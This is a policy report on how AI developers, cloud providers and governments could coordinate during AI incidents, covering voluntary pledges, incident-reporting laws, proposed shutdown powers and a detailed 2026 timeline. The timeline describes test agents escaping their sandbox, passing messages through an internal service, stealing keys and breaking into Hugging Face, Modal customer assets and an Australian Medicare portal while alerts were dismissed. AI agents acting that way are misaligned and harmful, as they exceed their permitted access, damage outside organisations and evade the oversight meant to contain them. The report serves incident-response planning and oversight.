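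Members don't always take the same position on emergencies. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Mistral, Cohere and six other companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments also backed. The companies promised to give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

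#### Links with governments

When the Forum launched in 2023, companies asked it to set up trusted ways of sharing information with governments and each other. Almost three years later, in its May brief, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with government partners. For now, many developers deal separately with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

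Meserole argued that the government should strengthen these arrangements and the existing ISACs because that would be quicker than creating new institutions. He has an interest in this advice, since his organisation runs one of the existing channels. He is probably right that it would be quicker for sharing warnings, but separate channels give foreign governments no obvious point of contact.

#### The incidents of 2026

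In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as its outside help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* included no statement on the break-in as of September. The Forum may have passed on a warning privately, but there is no public sign that it took part in the response.

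The Forum was badly placed to help at the start. OpenAI could not warn other members about an attack it had not noticed. Hugging Face knew about the attack but was not a member, so it could not use the Forum's channel to ask whose agents were in its systems.

The Forum could have been more useful afterwards. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that AI agents had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate. All four are members, and methods of escape fall within the agreement's scope. By comparing the cases, they could have learned whether the agents had exploited the same weaknesses. Neither the companies nor the Forum has said whether they made this comparison.

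#### A second body for the same companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create another organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tasks would include setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, supporting outside tests of models before release and accrediting auditors, according to Li's (2026) Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting.

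The companies have looked for a model to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private US body that supervises brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Authority can fine and expel its members, but it is effective largely because US law requires most brokers to join and a government regulator supervises it. An AI body with neither feature would depend on companies choosing to accept its decisions.

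The new authority might make incident reports more consistent, which would help investigators, but none of its reported tasks involves containing an incident in progress. Li also cites someone who has worked with the Forum and doubts that such organisations solve the underlying problems. This person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern.

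### Nvidia's proposal for sharing near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would include many companies that the Forum leaves out. More than 120 organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia, published plans for it on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, is also involved. Companies could report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and investigate the causes together. SAFE would turn the results into guidance, tests and detection rules for others to use. It would treat open and proprietary systems equally, and no single company could control its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

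Information about near misses is valuable because they are much more common than disasters and companies rarely publish them. If an agent tries several ways out of its test environment and fails, its developer may fix the weakest point and say nothing, even though another developer might be about to run a similar agent in an environment with the same weakness.

Most of SAFE's work would take place after an incident. The main exception is a principle that companies should promptly notify any organisation affected. In the hospital example, this could require a developer to warn the hospital group, which the Forum's agreement does not appear to require. The draft principles do not say how quickly "timely" notification must happen, or what SAFE would do if a company stayed silent. SAFE's supporters want it to focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement.

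A larger membership would also make confidentiality harder. A developer may be willing to describe a failed safeguard to five competitors under an agreement that their lawyers negotiated, but less willing to tell more than a hundred organisations. SAFE could let a small group of analysts see the full report and send everyone else only the lessons. The proposal was open for comment when its backers announced it, so these details were not yet settled.

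### A protocol that companies activate during an attack

Social media companies already have a joint procedure for some emergencies. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. People copied and edited the video, and Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017, then developed the joint procedure, called the Content Incident Protocol.

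GIFCT can activate the protocol when an attacker or accomplice has filmed or streamed a murder or attempted murder and the footage is spreading online. It alerts its members, who turn the video and its edited versions into digital fingerprints called hashes and add them to a shared database. Other members can check new uploads against the hashes without exchanging the video itself. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

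GIFCT activated the protocol four times in its first three years, after attacks in Halle, Germany (October 2019); Glendale, Arizona (May 2020); Buffalo, New York (May 2022); and Memphis, Tennessee (September 2022). The protocol is still rarely used. Companies and governments also rehearsed a shared crisis procedure in Wellington in December 2019. The Frontier Model Forum is not publicly known to have held a similar rehearsal.

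After the Buffalo attack, the protocol was useful because members could block copies of the video on their own services, but its main gap was that they could not remove copies from other sites. The streaming site Twitch cut its broadcast of the attack within two minutes of the first shots. But someone had saved a copy, which people watched more than three million times on Streamable, a smaller video site outside GIFCT, before the site took it down.

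Civil liberties groups have criticised GIFCT because outsiders cannot inspect its database to check whether companies also remove news reports or videos that could be evidence of crimes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called these arrangements "content cartels", in which companies act together and no single company is accountable for the result. Others have objected that the trigger depends on the attacker's video, so an attack without one may not qualify, however much other harmful material it produces. GIFCT later added lower levels of alert for such cases.

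The same sequence of steps could work for AI.

| Step | Content Incident Protocol | A possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attacker's footage of a killing is spreading online | An agent is active on outsiders' systems and nobody in charge of it can stop it |
| Who declares it | GIFCT | A duty officer whom the companies appoint |
| What members receive | Hashes of the video | The agent's network addresses, the model's name if known, and hashes of its access keys |
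| What each member does | Checks uploads and decides whether to remove matches | Searches its logs and decides whether to cancel keys or isolate machines |
| When it ends | The footage has largely stopped spreading | Members find no further activity and the known victims confirm that it has stopped |

Sending hashes of the access keys would let companies search their own records for the same keys without giving everyone keys that work. As with FS-ISAC's alerts, each company would decide for itself how to respond, which limits the antitrust risk.

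The trigger would be harder to judge than GIFCT's. A video of a killing is usually recognisable, but a company may need hours to work out that an agent has escaped, and may not want to admit it. Other members and outside victims should therefore be able to ask the duty officer to activate the protocol. The officer would need authority to do so before anyone had confirmed the cause, and the companies would have to accept some false alarms.

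The Forum's six members could adopt a protocol like this without a new law, though their lawyers would first need to agree which customer data they could exchange. They could test it in a weekend exercise with a hypothetical AI agent. The duty officer would also need emergency numbers for small cloud companies outside the Forum, because an agent could move to one of them.

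## What have developers promised or been ordered to do in an emergency?

Developers have made many promises about dangerous AI systems, and a few governments have turned some of them into law. A hospital group with a stranger's AI agent on its servers would need to know, for each promise or law, whom the developer must tell and how soon, what it must do to stop the agent, and what happens if it doesn't.

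| Undertaking | Whom the company tells, and how fast | What it does to stop the harm | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Trusted bodies, including its home government, where appropriate | Holds back a model whose risks exceed its own limits | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's own framework since February 2026 (voluntary) | The public, through risk reports | Pauses only in some circumstances | No legal penalty |
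| Cyber defence letter, August 2026 (voluntary) | Nobody in particular | Helps defenders with models, money and training | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 (voluntary) | Outside evaluators working inside the company | The company still decides | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | An outside auditor and a board committee | Maintains internal controls | No legal penalty |
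| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (in force) | The EU's AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | Restricts or withdraws a model if the European Commission requires it | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The state's emergency office in 15 days, or a public authority in 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Follows a response plan it wrote itself | Up to $1 million per violation |
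| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A state office in 72 hours | Follows a safety plan it wrote itself | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California shutdown plan (proposed) | The state in 48 hours, or 24 if catastrophe is imminent | Carries out a tested containment plan | The state orders a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department in 72 hours, and police in 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Obeys a federal order to suspend or restrict a model | Up to $1 million per reporting violation per day |
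| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Department of Homeland Security in 15 days | Keeps the ability to shut its systems down, and does so when ordered | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

### Promises the companies made themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more, including Nvidia, signed later. Each promised to decide how much risk from a model would be intolerable, to publish its plan for staying below that limit, and to hold a model back if it could not. They said only that they would work towards sharing information with each other.

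Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies set the limits themselves and can change them. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its framework and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change has a rationale, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but the promise now depends on rivals' progress.

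The pause pledge was not much use as an emergency plan because it concerned whether to build or release the next model. A developer can cancel a runaway agent's access key in minutes without pausing training. xAI's August 2025 framework is closer to what responders need. xAI says that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, it would take steps such as notifying law enforcement, cutting off the accounts involved and, if necessary, shutting the system down. These steps are sensible, but xAI decides when an event is serious enough to take them.

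In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who already works inside the company and has access to its systems could check its account of an incident within hours. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* gives this job to an independent evaluator. But an evaluator who relies on the company's goodwill may hesitate to contradict it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

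On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and has no legal force. An auditor might find weaknesses before an agent escapes, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at weekends, but neither the auditor nor the committee would be on duty during an escape.

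The cyber defence letter of 27 August is the voluntary document that comes closest to mutual aid. More than 100 organisations signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories want frontier developers to offer defenders access to models, funding, training and "hands-on support", and governments to share intelligence internationally. The letter includes no sums, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, so each signatory can decide how much to give. The help it describes would strengthen a hospital's defences over months, but the letter does not entitle a hospital under attack to demand anything from a developer.

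### Reporting duties already in law

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

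These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. In July, for example, OpenAI would have had no deadline until Hugging Face's disclosure apparently alerted it to what its agents had done. A deadline doesn't help a company notice an incident, and could give it a reason not to look hard for one.

The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. These powers suit a model that stays dangerous for weeks, because the Commission needs evidence and may first open a formal discussion with the company.

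Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and large developers must describe their incident response in a published framework, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. While lawmakers were considering the bill, California Assembly staff (2025) noted that it set no specific standards for what developers disclose. A developer could therefore comply with a thin response plan, as long as it followed the plan.

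In the hospital example, the developer might not have to report anything to California. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a failing booking system by itself causes neither. If the failure put patients in immediate danger, the developer would have a stronger case for reporting it within 24 hours, but someone would first have to tell the developer about the danger.

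New York's RAISE Act shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and Illinois passed a frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, before the first federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even 72 hours is too slow to help contain an escaped agent, so the reports are more useful for spotting patterns across developers. But no single office receives them all, and SB 53 exempts those filed in California from the state's public-records law, so a researcher abroad cannot compile them either.

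Lawsuits may worry companies more than fines. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, CalMatters reports. If he wins, companies will have a strong reason to contain their agents quickly, but their lawyers may also become more cautious about what the companies tell victims in the first hours.

### Proposals for ordering a shutdown

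A law can also let the government step in when a company doesn't act. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have laid some of the groundwork by requiring developers to have a way to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, he ordered officials to look at the idea again, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

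The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to prepare verified ways of containing their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The developer would have to act first, and the state would intervene only if the company could not or would not act in exceptional cases, such as when lives were at risk or a major cyberattack was under way.

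Under California's proposal, an emergency order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

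Under the containment plans described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. California officials concede that models already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

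Three federal proposals give the decision to different people.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power after it consults Commerce and intelligence officials.

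Anthropic has quietly offered lawmakers a third version, under which only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only after persuading a federal judge. The company has reason to want a judge involved, because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

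Involving a judge first makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes, which Anthropic has reason to fear. But judges need evidence, and in the first hours of an incident the company's own staff may be the only people who have it. California's approach, in which the order comes first and the court reviews it afterwards, seems better suited to an agent that is still spreading. It also does more harm when officials are wrong, because customers around the world may lose the service in the meantime. Anthropic's draft would also require independent evaluators to report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours, but that period starts when they finish their assessment, which could be long after they first suspected a problem.

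#### What would count as an emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered that break-in, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part. For the same reason, it would not cover the hospital example.

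The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its list of critical safety incidents includes losing control of a model and the theft of its weights, even if no one has been hurt. The 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer could not wait until an investigation was finished.

The hospital group could also report the incident to Commerce in confidence. But the official in charge would have to review every report from a developer, and could choose whether to review those from the public. This priority is odd because victims often notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

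Each large developer would also have to give Commerce three named contacts and update them every year. This would be a start toward an emergency directory, but the bill describes the main contact as someone who answers inquiries under the Act, and this duty does not require that person to be reachable at night. Commerce would publish the list of companies without the contact details, so a response team in another country would have to get a phone number through the U.S. government.

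#### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December. Newsom wants California's legislature to pass his within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if the legislature has not acted by then.

In Washington, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting, while her outline would override only weaker state laws. If the July version had passed, California's proposed 48-hour deadline might never have taken effect.

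### Planning for prevention to fail

A developer could comply with every law now in force and still not know what its cloud provider would do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' frameworks have the same weakness because they focus on prevention, through capability tests, limits on use and conditions for release, and neglect how organisations would work together if prevention failed.

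Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reached this conclusion by comparing leading developers' published frameworks with the literature on nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. He did not take a defined sample or count how many frameworks contain a response plan, so his finding is an informed reading that doesn't establish how common the gap is. xAI's promise to call law enforcement and shut systems down is a partial exception. He also describes the frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt, which was no longer true of Anthropic's when the paper appeared in March.

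Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but these triggers are internal and each covers one type of hazard. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and then fails to improve itself. There is no agreement on how dangerous this would be or who should be told what. If two companies and a government faced this case, they would be comparing their reasoning for the first time during the crisis.

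His explanation is that a company bears the whole cost of keeping staff on standby or agreeing to slow down in defined circumstances, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave it more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He draws on climate experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster, and stop cooperating when they don't know how much money is needed. Companies face the same uncertainty about what the others will do, though unlike the players they have lawyers, reputations and repeated dealings.

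Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and point out the gaps. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

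In the earlier delivery company example, Provider B refused for ten hours to isolate any servers without its customer's consent. With a registry, Provider B would have filed that condition in advance. If the developer's plan had assumed that every cloud provider would act at once, the authority could have spotted the mismatch and asked the two companies to agree on what evidence would be enough. Unlike a reporting deadline, this would have saved time during the incident.

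Companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges, or treat filing as a substitute for practice. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. He thinks global agreement is unrealistic for now and would begin with national registries or arrangements between two allies, designed to connect later. A national registry would be simpler to set up, but it would leave out foreign cloud providers and hospitals unless somebody invited them.

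### Helping other companies and other countries

None of the promises or laws in the table clearly requires a developer to help another company contain an incident. A developer that reported to the state on time could have met its reporting duty under SB 53 without telling the hospital group. The US agencies have asked developers to warn everyone affected, but this is only advice.

The EU AI Act already requires American companies that sell in Europe to report to an authority outside their own country. Governments outside the EU have no right to these reports, and the Act does not oblige developers to send engineers to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report an imminent threat to life to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction" over the incident. That could mean the police in the affected country, but a developer could reasonably read it as the FBI.

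Shutdown powers could protect people abroad without giving their governments any say. If California ordered a company in San Francisco to withdraw a model, a hospital in Nairobi would benefit as much as one in Los Angeles. But if California's officials saw no threat that met their standard, the Kenyan government could only ask them to reconsider.

Cloud and chip firms mostly fall outside these duties unless they also train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or begun to, so it would cover Amazon, Google or Microsoft as developers but not as hosts of other companies' agents. The AI Kill Switch Act might reach a little further, because one of its tests is based on what an operator earns from offering a system to others, and a cloud platform that resells another company's model could perhaps qualify. Of the shutdown proposals,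 only California's gives cloud providers a definite role, although the developer would still have to prepare the plan.

In Europe, older cybersecurity rules do apply to cloud providers and some chip firms. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers and data centres to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident affecting their services. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products, which can include chips, to give the same 24-hour warning when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. But if a customer's AI agent attacks a hospital from rented machines, the cloud provider may have no incident of its own to report, because those machines are working normally.

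NIS2 also covers hospitals. If the hospital group were in the EU, it would have 24 hours to warn its national authorities of a serious enough failure, and they would alert any other affected member states. The first legally required warning about an escaped agent could therefore come from its victim, days before the agent's developer had to tell anyone.

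## How did companies and governments respond when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, the first public warning about an escaped AI agent came from its victim, the model host Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, and OpenAI took another four days to discover that the agent was its own.

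### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, agents escaped their isolated environment and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline the same day, told its maker, the software company JFrog, about a flaw on 6 July, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

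According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the other team had seen the agents passing messages to each other through that service in May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the messages.

The agents took their first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Later that day they ran their own commands on one machine. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied passwords and access keys and downloaded four private code repositories.

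The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security staff had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own account. Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack in less than 58 hours. It could have been faster, because several of its security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody connected them during the attack.

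Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the log to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, just as they would have for an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did in hours what would usually take days.

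That disclosure came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the agents.

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The two companies were therefore in contact about the attack at least three days before either realised that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

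At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the keys because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. After the two companies shared their findings, they concluded in less than a day that they were probably investigating the same incident.

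OpenAI told the public on 21 July, in a post saying its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered the attack on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of the link to Hugging Face from the call about the keys.

OpenAI took longer to contain its models. It blocked the hacking test altogether on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version of the family still running and shut that down too.

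#### The reports

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

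Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a narrower assignment, 7 to 13 July. Both periods end before OpenAI noticed anything on 19 July, so the review did not examine how OpenAI handled the discovery. OpenAI's lawyers also retained CrowdStrike, which helped OpenAI check its main findings. The public record of the week between the end of the attack and the discovery of its source consists mainly of statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, which broadly agree.

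### Who else took part

The agents launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and were running commands there by 9 July. On 28 July Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that agents had hacked a customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal says its own platform was not breached. The customer had left the application open to anyone, which a cloud provider may easily miss.

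OpenAI said on 28 July that the agents had used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners. OpenAI also reported flaws in JFrog's software through ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and JFrog fixed them.

Hugging Face contacted the FBI about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had already done so when OpenAI called. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so its role in the investigation is unclear. The companies say they found the source by talking to each other.

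National response teams passed on public information. ThaiCERT, Thailand's team, relayed Hugging Face's announcement five days after it appeared, in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). It covered OpenAI's 28 July update three days later. Such notices are useful because Hugging Face had advised users to replace their access keys, and many users live outside the United States. But the notices came well after the attack had ended.

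On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time", and that safeguards on commercial models could keep defenders from using those models. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database.

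In the week of OpenAI's admission, Britain's AI Security Institute said that a model it was testing had tried to hack its testing systems but had done no damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. The institute did not name the model's developer. This was useful evidence that the problem went beyond one company, but the institute was reporting on its own tests and not helping Hugging Face.

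The Frontier Model Forum had no publicly known role in the response. The most useful foreign contribution was Z.ai's model, which Hugging Face could download without Z.ai having to do anything. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US model had attacked a US company and a Chinese model had helped with the defence.

### The Australian Medicare portal

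OpenAI agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI told the government 84 days after the access. It discovered the access 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the date in August, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The hearing came 26 days after the government was told and 110 days after the access.

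When OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June, the Medicare access was nine days old. A search of every outside system the company's agents had contacted might have found it then, or in July, after the link to Hugging Face became clear. Such a search is slow because the records cover many tests and agents may make a huge number of connections. But if an agent had picked up a working password on 18 June, the password could have stayed usable for twelve weeks before anyone in Australia knew to change it.

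OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but waited at least ten days to inform Australia. There may have been good reasons for the difference. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to cancel the stolen keys, and Hugging Face was already investigating a known attack. OpenAI may also have wanted to confirm the facts before telling a foreign government that its agents had been inside a health system. It could still have sent Australia a preliminary warning earlier and corrected it later if necessary.

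### What a standing contact network could have shortened

If developers, cloud companies, model hosts and national response teams had already had a network with staff on call at all hours, it would have shortened some of the delays in these two cases but not others.

| Interval | Delay | Could the network have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the break-in at Hugging Face | 14 days | Probably not. OpenAI had the evidence and could have stopped the test itself |
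| Break-in to Hugging Face cutting network access | Under 58 hours | Perhaps a little, if others had recognised the attack |
| End of the attack to the discovery of its source | 7 days | Yes, perhaps to a day or two |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to the first steps to stop the tests | 5.5 hours | No. This was internal |
| Discovery of the source to the shutdown of the last related model | 9 days | No. Only OpenAI could find and stop its own models |
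| Medicare access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | Only if somebody in Australia had noticed something and asked |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice to Australia | 10 to 40 days | Yes, to hours, if OpenAI had promised to give early warnings |

The network would have helped most in the week between the end of the Hugging Face attack and the discovery of its source. Hugging Face could have sent the attacker's server names and storage account to every frontier developer in confidence as soon as it had them, and OpenAI would have recognised its own server's name. Instead, Hugging Face told the public in general terms what had happened, and OpenAI's first enquiry was about its own data. It is not clear when Hugging Face first saw OpenAI's server name, so the network might have saved less than a full week.

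If the source had been found sooner, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents took over more of its research network on 19 July, and it could have warned the owners of the other accounts earlier. It would have helped Hugging Face little, since Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

A warning could have protected Hugging Face only if it came before the break-in on 11 July. According to OpenAI's records, agents in an unrelated project had already used other people's exposed keys to create files on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the later attack. But if companies had agreed to tell each other whenever an agent used a stranger's login details, Hugging Face would have had a reason in May to look for more such activity. OpenAI would still have had to notice the activity first, and the team that saw agents on the internet may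 not have known what the agents were doing there.

A network could also have approved Hugging Face's staff in advance to use commercial models without the safeguards that blocked them. After the attack, OpenAI added the company to such a scheme, which it calls trusted access. Hugging Face advises other defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords from leaving their systems. A large company can do that, but a small clinic would probably need help from a provider.

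A directory of contacts would have done little in the Medicare case, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre already belongs to FIRST and OpenAI could have found its number in minutes. The problem seems to have been that OpenAI had no obligation to call early, while the facts were still uncertain. No US or EU reporting law would have entitled Australia to that call. Members of a network would therefore have to agree on how much evidence justifies a warning, as well as whom to call.

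A contact network cannot fix poor communication inside a company. In May, one OpenAI team had information that their colleagues handling the July alert needed. If a foreign response team had called OpenAI's emergency number on 10 July, whoever answered might not have known about either alert.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. It says its monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, at any time of day for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working out who decides when to inform affected outsiders, which would have mattered in the Medicare case.

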